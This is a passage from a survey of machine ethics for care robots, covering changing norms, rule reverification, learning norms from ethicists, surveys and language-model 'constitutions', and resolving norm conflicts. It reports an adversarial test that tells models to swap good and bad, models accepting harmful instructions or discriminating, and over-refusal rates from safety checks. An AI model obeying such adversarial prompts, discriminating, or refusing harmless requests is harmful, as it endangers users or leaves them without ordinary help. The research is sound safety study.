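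The tree also simplifies how norms end. The formal definition gives each norm separate activation and deactivation conditions, but in the tree a norm ends as soon as its activation condition stops being true. A duty to call for help could then lapse because the man on the floor had rolled out of the camera's view. Designers can avoid this by writing conditions that refer to the past, which the tree's logic permits, such as "was someone on the floor in the last four minutes?"

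When the robot meets something new, it substitutes the most similar thing it knows. Two things count as similar if they appear in similar scenarios. For a guest cooking in the kitchen, it uses the norms for the owner cooking there. That is reasonable for fire safety but bad for consent. A woman who moves into a care-home room will sleep, eat and dress in the same places as the man who had it before her. If he agreed to a camera, the robot could wrongly apply his consent to her.

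Krishnamoorthy tested the tree together with the modular planner in a kitchen built in Minecraft. The stove catches fire as a child comes in. If she approaches the fire, the robot leads her away and returns to put it out. If she goes to the window, the robot deals with the fire first. When there is no fire, the robot does nothing, even if she walks up to the stove, which is safe only if the stove is cold. The robot received a symbolic description of the room from the game, and the other characters followed a script, so the test covers switching between norms but not perception. A separate study found that the tree used far less memory and search time than a plain table of scenarios, but it does not report how often the tree picks the right norms.

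### Changes that nobody planned for

A new resident, a revised care plan or a new law changes the knowledge base itself. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) includes tasks that people add, remove or update during operation among the changes a robot must adapt to, and a revised care plan is a clear example. Norms can also change without anyone editing the knowledge base. Steinert and Coggins include outdated norms, and norm change that technology causes, in their list of seven troubles with norm-compliant robots. If residents no longer mind a robot entering without knocking because it has done so for a year, it is hard to say whether the norm has changed or the robot has weakened it.

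The easiest changes to handle are those that the user states. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give a logic for working out what a person currently permits from everything she has said. For private information, the default is that the robot shares nothing. The order of her statements sometimes matters:

| She first says | She later says | The robot may share |
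|---|---|---|
| Don't share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | her prescriptions, with him only |
| You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Don't share my medical records | nothing |
| Don't tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | the records, but not her prescriptions with him |

A later permission overrides an earlier ban only if the ban covers everything the permission covers. In the last row it doesn't, so the ban survives, which errs on the side of privacy. But statements don't expire. If a man says "don't call my daughter" after a quarrel and two years later says "you may call my family if I fall", the robot still may not call her unless he remembers the ban and mentions her when he gives permission.

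The SocialBot program correctly answered the questions in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. Each dialogue contained only two norms and one question, all about sharing likes and dislikes, so the test doesn't show how the program handles years of remarks. The logic also covers only one person's norms at a time and treats duties as permissions. For example, "You must tell my children" allows the robot to tell them but doesn't require it to.

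### Changing the plan, and negotiating the norm

Once a norm applies, the robot may have to rearrange a task it has already started. Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that bumps into someone while collecting a packet at a post office. This triggers a norm about apologising that was already in the system, and the robot adds an apology to its workflow, the ordered set of tasks in its plan. A 2025 paper by Partis and colleagues on *norm-aware workflow adaptation* addresses the harder case, in which an agent must pick up signals about norms during operation and update its behaviour to match. Calinescu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, cite it as a step beyond fixed rule sets. They still list such adaptation as an open challenge, because it has to preserve the guarantees that engineers proved before deployment.

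Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose going further in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the limits set by law, regulation and safety, and *soft ethics*, the choices that remain within those limits. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment must obey aviation rules, but how far it may disturb wildlife or film near houses can depend on the season, the place and the people affected. The drone should treat people's preferences on these matters as uncertain, keep updating them, and negotiate a compromise when people disagree. Designers would write *meta-requirements* for how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the hard limits, rather than fix the preferences themselves.

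Nobody has tested this scheme as a whole. Autili and colleagues say they offer a research agenda, not a concrete solution. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes an earlier method that let robots negotiate whose ethical preferences should come first, for instance in using a lift, but it worked only between two parties.

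The proposal is attractive for matters such as when the robot vacuums a shared corridor, but risky for consent. If three residents want a camera in a shared bedroom and the fourth refuses, her refusal should not be open to negotiation, and the law may not protect her in every such case. Residents who cannot speak up would also do badly in a negotiation, a problem that Autili and colleagues raise. The system also needs a way to revise its hard limits when the law changes.

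### Who may change a rule

The formal definition records who issued each norm, but the modular planner's algorithms never use that entry. Some recent designs at least restrict what software may do. In *CRAFT* (2026), a control system for robots, a site's declared rules sit in a separate store, and no learned proposal can relax them. That still leaves the question of which people may edit the store. One possible division for a care robot is:

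| Person | Could change alone | Would need someone else's agreement for |
|---|---|---|
| User | reminders, consent to recording, who may receive news | a ban on all emergency calls |
| Family | their own contact details and visiting times | the user's consent, unless they have legal authority |
| Carer | mealtimes and routines in the care plan | access to private conversations |
| Operator | limits that the hardware requires | any looser use of the user's data |
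| Regulator | legal limits | individual preferences |

Such a table is hard to apply to Brenda and Brian Marquis. Brian has dementia, and Brenda, his wife and carer, depends on the robot for her own time away. If only Brian could change his reminders, they might stay wrong for months, but letting Brenda change everything would leave him with no say.

For cameras, where restriction is usually the safe choice, a robot can apply new restrictions at once and require confirmation only for new permissions. The same policy is unsafe for emergency calls, because an abusive relative would want the robot to be told "never call anyone." For rules like that, the robot could keep the old rule in force for a day, ask the user again when nobody else is in the room, and notify a contact outside the household. None of these steps reliably detects coercion, because a frightened person may give the same answer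 in private, and the outside contact may be the one applying the pressure.

Mistakes in a new rule are easier to catch if the robot describes a concrete consequence of it ("if you fall and say no, I won't call anyone for a minute") instead of repeating the user's words. The robot can also apply the rule to last month's log and show what the robot would have done differently. Autili and colleagues want a record of the preferences, limits and circumstances behind each adaptation, so that auditors can check it later. They leave open how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it. The record would be sensitive, since it would show, for example, that a woman had asked the robot to keep something from her husband.

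### What has to be proved again

Changing a rule is technically simple. Calinescu and colleagues say their robot's rules can be updated after a change in consent or emergency procedures without retraining the whole agent, and *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* also keeps the rules separate from the system's own logic. However, proofs completed before an update cover only the old rules.

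Adding a rule can make the set contradictory or too restrictive, but it can't create a new gap, because it only reduces what the robot is allowed to do. Deleting a rule can open a gap and, less obviously, create a conflict. For example, the robot that made its second check early could not then keep both its 12-hourly checks and its limit of two entries in any 24 hours. A third rule banning early checks would have prevented this. If a family deleted that rule because it seemed fussy, the conflict could happen again. So the whole set needs checking after either kind of change.

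That check takes less than a minute with Feng and colleagues' tool, but a carer who changes a rule at night has no ethicist to consult about the repairs. Designers could instead offer a menu of settings and check every combination before delivery. At a minute per combination, ten yes-or-no settings would take about 17 hours to check, but twenty would take two years. Any change outside the menu would have to wait for the designers.

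When a norm changes, the robot's design also needs rechecking, even if the design has stayed the same. Calinescu and colleagues describe a faulty design in which ALMI keeps fetching ingredients for a while after a fall and calls for help only after five minutes. Their verification tool rejects the design because the limit is four minutes. With a six-minute limit, the same design would have passed, but if the limit were later cut to four, the proof would no longer show that the robot complies.

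When a norm changes, a modular planner's stored policies that don't involve that norm each remain valid on their own. But a guarantee that the robot reaches its goal may no longer hold, because a new policy can form a loop with an unchanged one.

A rule may also change before a period set under it has ended. Suppose a resident agrees to a camera for 30 days, and on day 20 a new law limits such consent to 14. The robot must either stop recording at once or finish the 30 days, and either keep or delete the video recorded since day 14. Legislators often write transitional provisions for such cases, and a robot's rule set needs them too. Otherwise, the robot's behavior will depend on how the programmer implemented the timer.

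## Learning norms from people and language models

Designers try to have robots learn norms instead of writing them all by hand. One reason is that specialists' rules can have gaps, such as the 38 that Feng and colleagues found. Another is that customs differ between homes in ways that an engineer elsewhere won't know. People can often judge a particular case confidently even if they can't state the rule behind their judgment. A learning program collects such judgments and looks for a rule that fits them and can also settle new cases. Context trees use this method to learn when a norm is active, but designers also need a source for the norm's content. They have tried ethicists, ordinary members of a community, and language models, which have learned many moral judgments from text.

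### Judgments from ethicists

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) start from the idea that ethicists agree about many particular cases, especially about how machines should treat people. They would keep machines out of decisions on which ethicists have no consensus. In their program, GenEth, an ethicist compares two actions in a dilemma, says which is better, and scores how much each one satisfies or violates the duties involved. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's.

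One of their cases concerns a car that can take over from its driver, who keeps drifting in and out of his lane on an empty road. Taking over scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving him in control scores −1 for staying in lane and 1 for autonomy. The ethicist prefers taking over, so the program learns that a gain of 2 in lane-keeping can justify a loss of 2 in autonomy.

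GenEth's principle consists of clauses, each listing minimum differences between two actions' scores on the duties. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. The program starts with minimums so low that everything passes, then raises them until every wrong verdict in the training cases fails and every right one still passes. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a duty or use finer scores.

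A small set of cases can produce crude clauses. The program learned five clauses from six driving cases. Under the first, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 higher on staying in lane, regardless of its other effects. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, staying in lane satisfies this clause, while swerving satisfies another clause about preventing imminent harm to people. Each action is then preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson expect more cases to refine the principle, and a single case like this one would probably fix the fault.

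### Charge, remind or check?

The Andersons' eldercare robot, which they call a value-driven agent, has ten yes-or-no perceptions (such as "low battery" and "refused medication"), six actions and seven duties. A decision tree, built from an ethicist's examples, turns the perceptions into a score for each action on each duty. The learned principle then sorts the actions, and the robot takes the first. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give these scores for what appears to be the moment a medicine falls due:

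| Duty | Charge the battery | Remind about medicine | Check on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| stay ready for use | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| do good to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three actions score 0 on the other four duties, which include respecting autonomy and preventing long immobility.

Reminding scores 2 higher than charging on commitments and 2 lower on readiness. The principle, which Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) print in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, has ten clauses. Under one of them, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better on commitments, no worse on harm or immobility, at most 3 worse on readiness and at most 2 worse on doing good. Reminding meets these conditions, and charging is not preferable to reminding under any clause. Reminding is also preferable to checking, because it is 2 better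 on commitments and equal on everything else. The robot therefore gives the reminder, the same choice that Anderson and colleagues show.

If the man has also been sitting still for hours, checking might score 1 for preventing immobility and the other two actions −1 (invented figures). The principle now ranks checking above charging, but it doesn't rank checking against reminding. Checking scores 2 lower than reminding on commitments and 2 higher on preventing immobility, and no clause allows a deficit of 2 on either. The choice might then depend on the order in which the program happens to compare the actions. The real decision tree may never produce these scores, but GenEth guarantees correct verdicts only for its training cases.

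Liao and colleagues also discuss the case of a patient who has refused his medicine after a reminder. The robot can notify an overseer at once or warn the patient that it will. Both actions score 1 on preventing harm, but warning scores −1 on autonomy and notifying scores −2, so the robot warns him first. This is closer to Ross's view of duties than the tolerance for a whole car trip was, because the duties compete in the same situation. In an early version, which ran on a small Nao robot, an overseer entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The scores changed as the hours passed. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version for a simulated and a real robot.

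To test the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas from four domains. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four ethicists' answers matched in 95 of 112 cases, or 85%. In every dilemma, most of the five chose the program's answer.

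This is decent evidence that other ethicists accept the project ethicist's verdicts, but weaker evidence that the principles generalise, because about 60% of the questions were training cases and around eleven were new. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is the closest of the four domains to the fallen man who refuses help. The test covered medication reminders but not the ten-clause principle. It also used written dilemmas, so it couldn't show whether a robot would score its actions wrongly because a sensor missed something.

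### Surveys and observed behaviour

A small group of ethicists can't know what the residents of a particular home expect of one another. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm by its community, its context, the action, how strongly people demand or forbid that action, and how many people comply. The strength runs from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to 1 for the strictest requirement. Demand separates a norm from a habit. Many people take milk in their coffee without insisting that others do, but people in a coffee shop do insist that others queue.

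A robot that only watches people can estimate how many follow a practice, but it will struggle to tell whether anyone demands it. Malle and colleagues asked people instead. In their first study, 80 online participants each saw four pictures of places, from a set of eight that included a library, a beach and a boardroom. Participants had a minute per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" if they were in one group, or "not allowed to do here" if they were in the other.

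The required actions were more specific to their context than the prohibitions were. Of the 80 most common required actions (ten for each place), 70 came up for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions.

In the second study, 100 people saw photographs of four places and judged 14 actions for each. Half of the actions came from the first study's answers for that place and half from its answers for other places. More than 90% accepted the requirements given for the same place, and about half accepted those from other places. Acceptance of prohibitions ranged from 70% to 82% and differed only slightly between the two sources. Some prohibitions from other places may well apply in both, but the result suggests that people agree rather easily when someone proposes that a thing is forbidden. A robot that learned its prohibitions this way might end up with too many. Designers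 would also have to repeat the survey in the home, because the participants judged how people should behave in photographed places, and residents may want different conduct from a machine.

Malle and colleagues suggest storing a norm's strength and prevalence as intervals where the evidence is uncertain, possibly with Dempster–Shafer theory, which distinguishes "no" from "don't know". Suppose 12 of 20 residents say that the robot must stay out of the dining room during meals, 3 say it may come in, and 5 don't know. Support for the ban is at least 12/20 (0.6) and could be as high as 17/20 (0.85) if all the undecided came to favour it. Sampling error is a separate source of uncertainty. If those 20 people were a random sample from a larger community, the share of that community who say the robot must stay out could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A cautious robot could act when the interval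 is narrow and ask a carer when it is wide.

The survey gives only what Malle and colleagues call a starting norm base. They propose following it with a game in which the software suggests a sequence of actions for a given context and people correct it. Tests in virtual reality would follow, and a physical robot would come last.

### Constitutions for robots that run on language models

Some robots now take their instructions from a language model, or from a vision-language model, which also handles images. Designers can give such a model its norms in plain English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call a list of such rules a constitution and simply place it at the start of the model's prompt. Their team at Google DeepMind also generated constitutions automatically:

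1. They took a photograph of an ordinary home or office.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed a dangerous change, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it.
3. Gemini wrote some background for the new scene, a few good and bad instructions, and a rule against the bad ones.
4. A further program merged thousands of such rules and left out those that overlapped or conflicted.

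In a last step, called auto-amending, a language model generates a situation in which a rule goes wrong and then revises the rule. For example, a robot that may never injure a human can't perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

The same process produced a benchmark, ASIMOV, which also draws on reports of injuries from American hospitals. Each question describes or shows a situation and an instruction, and the model has to say whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that match human judgments. In the "adversary" condition, the prompt tells the model to swap good and bad but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

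| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' best score, 84.3%, is an average of the normal and adversary conditions. Most of the gain over using no constitution comes from the adversary condition, where a model without rules mostly gives wrong answers. Under normal conditions the gain is about four points, and even that is somewhat inflated because the constitution was the best of 339. A short text about being a good person did slightly better under those conditions, and the 32 generated rules did worse than no rules. A long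 constitution therefore seems useful mainly as protection against a model that someone has tampered with.

The researchers rightly want people to review a constitution before a robot uses it, but the winning one has around 50,000 words, which is a lot for a household to review. Even a short constitution can contain a conflict that is easy to miss. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions" and also not to hesitate to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe. A robot that finds a man unconscious on the floor can't do both, because he can't consent. Feng and colleagues' tool could find that conflict if the rules were written formally, but it can't process ordinary English. A language model might well resolve the conflict sensibly, though nobody could prove beforehand that it will.

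### Judging a scene and acting in one

An ASIMOV score measures answers to questions, but a robot can answer correctly and still do the wrong thing. To act correctly around a child, it has to notice the child, recognize that the child matters to the task, judge the instruction, and then move safely. If it judges the instruction correctly 88% of the time, gets each of the other three stages right 95% of the time (an invented figure), and errors are independent, it handles about 75% of situations correctly.

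A model's usefulness also depends on how common undesirable instructions are. In a home, nearly all instructions are harmless. Suppose 1 in 100 is undesirable, and the model judges both kinds correctly 88% of the time. Out of 1,000 instructions, it would stop about 9 of the 10 undesirable ones but also refuse about 119 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes, and a family would probably switch the check off within a week.

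Sermanet and colleagues saw mistakes of this kind when they connected their model to a live video call. The model correctly allowed cutting a banana with a knife and correctly rejected it when a hand lay on the board. But it once rejected cutting the banana because it classed the fruit as fragile. In another test, they gave a separate checking model seven dangerous driving commands that a compromised model might produce. With suitable prompts, the checker caught all seven without a constitution, but a checker that rejected every command would also have scored 100%.

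Google DeepMind's next benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is closer to the situations a robot meets in service. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it adds generated videos, wider coverage of real injuries, and tasks about the physical limits of a particular robot. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give examples such as judging whether a box is too heavy to lift and whether to hand hot coffee to a child. They found that models did worse with images and video than with text, and often failed to respect a particular robot's physical limits. Smaller models and models given less computing time also did worse, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

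*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* measures how far AI models fall short of standards such as IEC 61508, which grades the reliability of safety functions. At its lowest level, a function that is rarely needed must fail less than one time in ten when it is needed. On the first ASIMOV benchmark, the model using the best constitution got 12.3% of its answers wrong in normal use. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of those errors were false alarms and the model is old. But the standard's higher levels require failure rates ten, a hundred and a thousand times lower than the lowest level does.

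In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic together with its Gemini Robotics 2 models. This benchmark tests how an agent coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty, which takes more than a single yes or no. The reasoning model in that family takes in text, images, video and audio but puts out only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so other parts of a robot still have to turn its conclusions into movement. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions and doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. That objection seems right, because a model could pass every test and still lack the information that a resident has asked the robot to stay out of her room.

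Robots can also wrong people without physically endangering them. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks that a robot might face, such as deciding whom to trust, and varied the description of the person. Models labelled people untrustworthy when the description was "gypsy" or "mute", but not when it was "European" or "able-bodied". Models also accepted harmful instructions, including ones to take away people's mobility aids. The tests examined text output, and newer models may do better. Varying the description will remain a useful test, because an average score easily hides discrimination. If 2% of a benchmark's questions concerned deaf residents and a model got all of them wrong, its score would fall by at most two percentage points.

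### When the learned norm is a bad one

All of these methods learn what people judge, expect or write, and people can share bad expectations. Two philosophers argue that people follow norms because others expect them to, which is no evidence that the norms do any good. They make this argument in their list of seven troubles with norm-compliant robots, which also includes the outdated norms and technology-driven norm change discussed earlier.

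Some norms are unjust to people who had no part in choosing them. Designers who consult mostly Christian or non-religious Europeans might build a receptionist robot that politely asks every visitor to uncover their face, which would insult some Muslim women. Experts who pick norms for everyone else's good are being paternalistic, a criticism one could make of GenEth. Letting users vote gives the decision to the majority, and majorities have supported racial segregation.

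A community's real norm can also be unclear. In one study, many students disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they wrongly thought their friends approved. Social scientists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, and a survey about what one is "supposed to do" would record the drinking norm as genuine. People also keep following norms they openly reject, because habit is easier. For example, a company committed to equality may still choose a male voice for the robot that gives orders. A robot that follows such a norm reinforces it, because its behaviour looks like further evidence that everyone approves.

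Norms also change. When a few people start to ignore one, nobody can tell at first whether they are being rude or the norm is changing. A robot that updates quickly will copy bad manners, but slowing its updates will make it reinforce norms that people are abandoning.

These problems show that a norm's popularity is poor evidence that it is good, but they don't show that robots should stop learning norms. A robot has to know a custom to depart from it tactfully, and most of the problems apply equally to rules that a committee writes. The philosophers themselves want the research to continue, and they suggest focus groups in which people say whether they endorse a norm or follow it because they think others expect it. For each norm, designers could have the robot store what people do, what they think others expect, and what they want for themselves.

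A care home might get all twenty residents into nightclothes by half past six, before the evening shift shrinks to two people, and buy a robot to carry nightclothes to the rooms and prompt people to change. If the robot learned from behaviour, it would see nearly everyone comply every night. A survey of what residents are supposed to do at half past six would show near-total agreement. A vision-language model would probably not label an image of a woman in a dressing gown as undesirable. GenEth might do better, but only if its ethicist had included a case about bedtimes.

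Suppose someone asks the residents in private, and 14 of the 20 say they hate the routine, though most of the 14 assume that the others don't mind it. The third record shows this dislike, which the other methods missed. It also makes a vote unnecessary, since the robot can give its prompt at half past six to the six who like the routine, and to the others whenever they choose.

If the robot stops prompting 14 care home residents to go to bed early, two staff may have to help them all at ten o'clock, and some could wait an hour or sleep in their clothes. The robot can report that the custom is unpopular, but only the home can pay for a third person on the evening shift. Some residents may also say they don't mind because they depend on the staff who are asking, so someone from outside the home would have to ask them. Others have dementia and can't reliably say what they want, but the home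 could ask their families, who may remember, for example, that a woman never went to bed before eleven.

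## Choosing when norms or ethical theories conflict

Even a robot with good norms sometimes cannot follow all of them. Suppose a care robot must not enter the bathroom while someone is washing, and must help anyone who has fallen. It hears a thud from the bathroom while a woman is in there. She may have fallen, but most such noises come from dropped shampoo bottles. Whether the robot enters or stays out, it risks breaking a norm.

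If a robot has to put clean towels in the bathroom by nine, and someone is still washing behind the closed door then, the norm against entering conflicts with the task. Ethical theories can also give different verdicts on a plan even when nobody disputes the facts. Under one theory, whether the robot may enter depends on the harm this would prevent, while another theory rules it out entirely. Tools that check SLEEC rules can find some conflicts between norms before the robot enters service, but people still have to decide which norm takes priority.

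### A thud behind the bathroom door

The robot could carry on with its work, enter at once, or call through the door and enter if nobody answers. Calling out breaks a minor norm against disturbing people while they wash. As an invented example, suppose 2% of such thuds are falls, 5% of fallen women wrongly say they are fine, and an unhurt woman fails to hear the robot 8% of the time. The weights, also invented, are 1,000 for leaving a fallen person without help, 50 for entering and 5 for disturbing the woman.

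| Plan | Chance of leaving her without help | Chance of entering | Calls out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry on | 2% | 0 | no | 20 |
| call out first | 0.1% | 9.7% | yes | 10.9 |
| enter at once | 0 | 100% | no | 50 |

A robot that minimises weighted cost calls out before entering. A robot that follows a strict priority order compares the plans on the highest norm and uses lower norms only to break ties. Helping a person who has fallen ranks highest, so this second robot enters at once.

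A third method ranks whole plans by the principles they break and picks the least bad. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an agent that chooses plans this way, according to a given ethical policy. In the bathroom example, the robot's choice depends on how someone labels the plans. If the labels record what will probably happen, the robot carries on, because she probably hasn't fallen and carrying on breaks no principle. If they record what could happen, the robot enters, because only entering avoids any risk of leaving her on the floor. Whoever labels the plans therefore has to decide how much a 2% chance matters before the agent ranks them.

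The three methods agree when the facts are clear. If the robot knows that she has fallen, they all select entering, which has a penalty of 50, compared with 102.5 for calling out first and 1,000 for carrying on. They disagree when the robot is unsure whether she has fallen, as it usually is when listening through a door.

Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the choice. The agent's beliefs can be wrong, and the best plan may not be among those available. A programmer usually writes such an agent's plans in advance, so if nobody wrote one for calling through the door, the robot can only enter unannounced or carry on with what it was doing.

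### What weights add up to

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a temporal-logic formula and a weight. At every step, the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one adds a penalty equal to its weight, discounted by γ. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. These penalties let it compare policies even when the norms can't all hold. A planner that only maximises the chance of keeping every norm can't do this, because that chance is then zero for every policy.

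One example is a simulated vacuum robot in two rooms with one person. Its norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to someone who is speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200), and not to let people get hurt (40,000). When it finds broken glass, vacuuming it up would damage the robot, a violation with a weight of 200. Leaving the glass for even one step has an expected weight of at least 5,001, because there is a one-in-eight chance that the person walks in and gets hurt. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass.

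In another run, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The penalty for interrupting is about 4, since the call may end before the robot arrives. The penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 at Kasenberg and Scheutz's discount factor, γ = 0.99. The total of 104 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is. With γ at 0.995, the same plan would have a penalty of about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the totals finite, and they concede that it is debatable whether later violations are less wrong.

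Discounting also limits how far small breaches can add up. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 100, so no amount of dirt can outweigh an injury weighted at 40,000. But a robot in long service needs a γ much closer to 1, such as the 0.9999997 in the earlier example with one-minute steps. The limit is then over three million, and 28 days of dirty floor outweigh an injury to a person, even if the designer chose 40,000 to mean that this should practically never happen.

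Some trade-offs of this kind are reasonable. In the bathroom example, the weighted robot stops calling out if the chance of a fall drops below about 1%. People don't check every noise either, and they accept a small risk in return for peace. But the robot makes every trade-off this way, including ones that people would refuse to make.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because planning time grows exponentially with the number of norms, as it did for the full model that Krishnamoorthy and colleagues built. Explanations could suffer too, because the answer to which norm the robot broke at a given time may change later. At every step, the program chooses again which norms to count as suspended at earlier steps, so that the total comes out lowest.

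### When the top norm decides everything

A strict order of norms avoids having to decide how many minor violations would outweigh a grave wrong, but lower norms then matter only when plans tie on the higher ones. If preventing unnoticed falls ranks above privacy, the robot enters even when the chance of a fall is one in a million and the woman has begged it to stay out. Most actions slightly change the chance that a fall goes unnoticed, so exact ties are rare and her privacy would hardly ever affect the choice.

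The designers could tell the robot to ignore differences in risk smaller than one percentage point. Suppose plans A, B and C have a 0%, 0.8% and 1.6% risk of leaving a fallen woman without help, and each riskier plan is better for privacy. The robot prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs in risk by less than a point. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 1.6 points. These preferences form a cycle, so the plan the robot picks may depend on the order in which it compares them.

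Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest ranking classes of norms in a strict order and using weights only within each class. Their program uses only weights, and they leave strict orders to future work. Combining the two seems the best of these options for a care robot, provided there are few classes and the top one covers only serious harm. It still needs a cut-off for negligible risks, which has the problem just described.

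### When a norm blocks the task

The towels are an easier case. Waiting until she has finished breaks no norm, so the robot delivers them late whether it ranks norms above tasks or looks for the least bad plan, unless someone has made punctuality a principle.

Weighing a robot's task against its other norms can lead to the wrong choice. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat cleaning, the robot's task, as one more norm. When a puddle that could damage the robot is drying by itself, the robot waits three steps, for a penalty of 2.97 rather than 200, and cleans the other room if that gets dirty. But if a robot bringing towels has a penalty of 1 for each minute of delay and 50 for entering while someone is bathing, with no discounting, and it expects the bath to last another hour, it goes in immediately because waiting would add up to 60. That would be unacceptable from a human attendant.

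Treating norms as constraints on the robot's plan, as Svegliato and colleagues do, is safer than weighing the task against them. Sometimes, though, a delay does moral harm. If the robot has come to get a resident's heart medicine from the bathroom cabinet, waiting may hurt her, so the designers should make bringing the medicine a norm too.

### Learning priorities from complaints

Most people would find it hard to put a number on privacy, but they can say when a robot has got something wrong. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose an agent that learns its priorities from such corrections. Its rules have the form "this fact is a reason for that action", and some rules have priority over others. There are no weights. At each step the agent:

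1. finds the rules whose facts hold,
2. works out which of the required actions it can't do together,
3. drops any rule that a conflicting rule with higher priority defeats, and
4. blocks every action that doesn't fit the remaining obligations.

An ordinary learned policy then chooses among the actions that are left.

In one example, an agent delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge. A person on the bridge is a reason to wait, because crossing would push them into the water. A person drowning is a reason to rescue them. If someone on the bridge blocks the way to someone drowning, the agent can't do both, and an agent with no priorities yet picks at random. If it waits, a "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, tells it that it should have carried out the rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds the rule that a drowning person is a reason for rescue, if it lacks it, and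 ranks it above every rule it was acting on.

This could work well in the bathroom case. If the robot stays outside while a woman lies hurt, a carer can tell it that it should have checked because there was a thud. But if the robot walks in a week later after hearing a bottle drop, the woman may tell it that it should have stayed out because she was washing. Each rule would then rank above the other. Baum and colleagues use a logic from the philosopher John Horty, in which each rule would defeat the other and apparently neither would bind, leaving the robot free to do anything. They leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to use a program with consistent rules as the first judge.

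The carer and the woman may not disagree. Perhaps she was singing, and if she had said "because you could hear me singing", the robot would have learned a new rule that singing outweighs the thud, and the carer's correction would still stand. Whoever judges the robot's behaviour therefore has to name the fact that made the difference, and the robot needs a way to detect it.

One correction can also change too much, because the agent ranks the new reason above every rule it was acting on, including those unrelated to the mistake. If the robot was also keeping a fire exit clear while it stood outside the bathroom, checking on thuds would now outrank keeping the exit clear. Baum and colleagues have not yet tested the agent, so it isn't known how many corrections a household would have to make.

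### When the theories disagree

All these methods assume that the designers agree on how to judge a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats doubt about moral principles as a difficulty in addition to doubt about what will happen. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) try to handle both. They set out a *Multi-Moral Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, in which an agent tries to reach a goal while several moral theories judge its policies. Their example is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla.

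| Input | In their main test |
|---|---|
| states, actions and probabilities | Hal waits, or goes to Carla's house and searches |
| a fixed horizon | 200 minutes until a delivery, in 10-minute steps |
| moral considerations, the facts a theory looks at | Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare, whether there is a theft |
| moral theories, ranked, with ties allowed | Hal's interests, Carla's interests, a ban on theft |
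| a goal, a cost for each step and a budget | Hal has insulin; each step costs 1; the budget is 18.5 |

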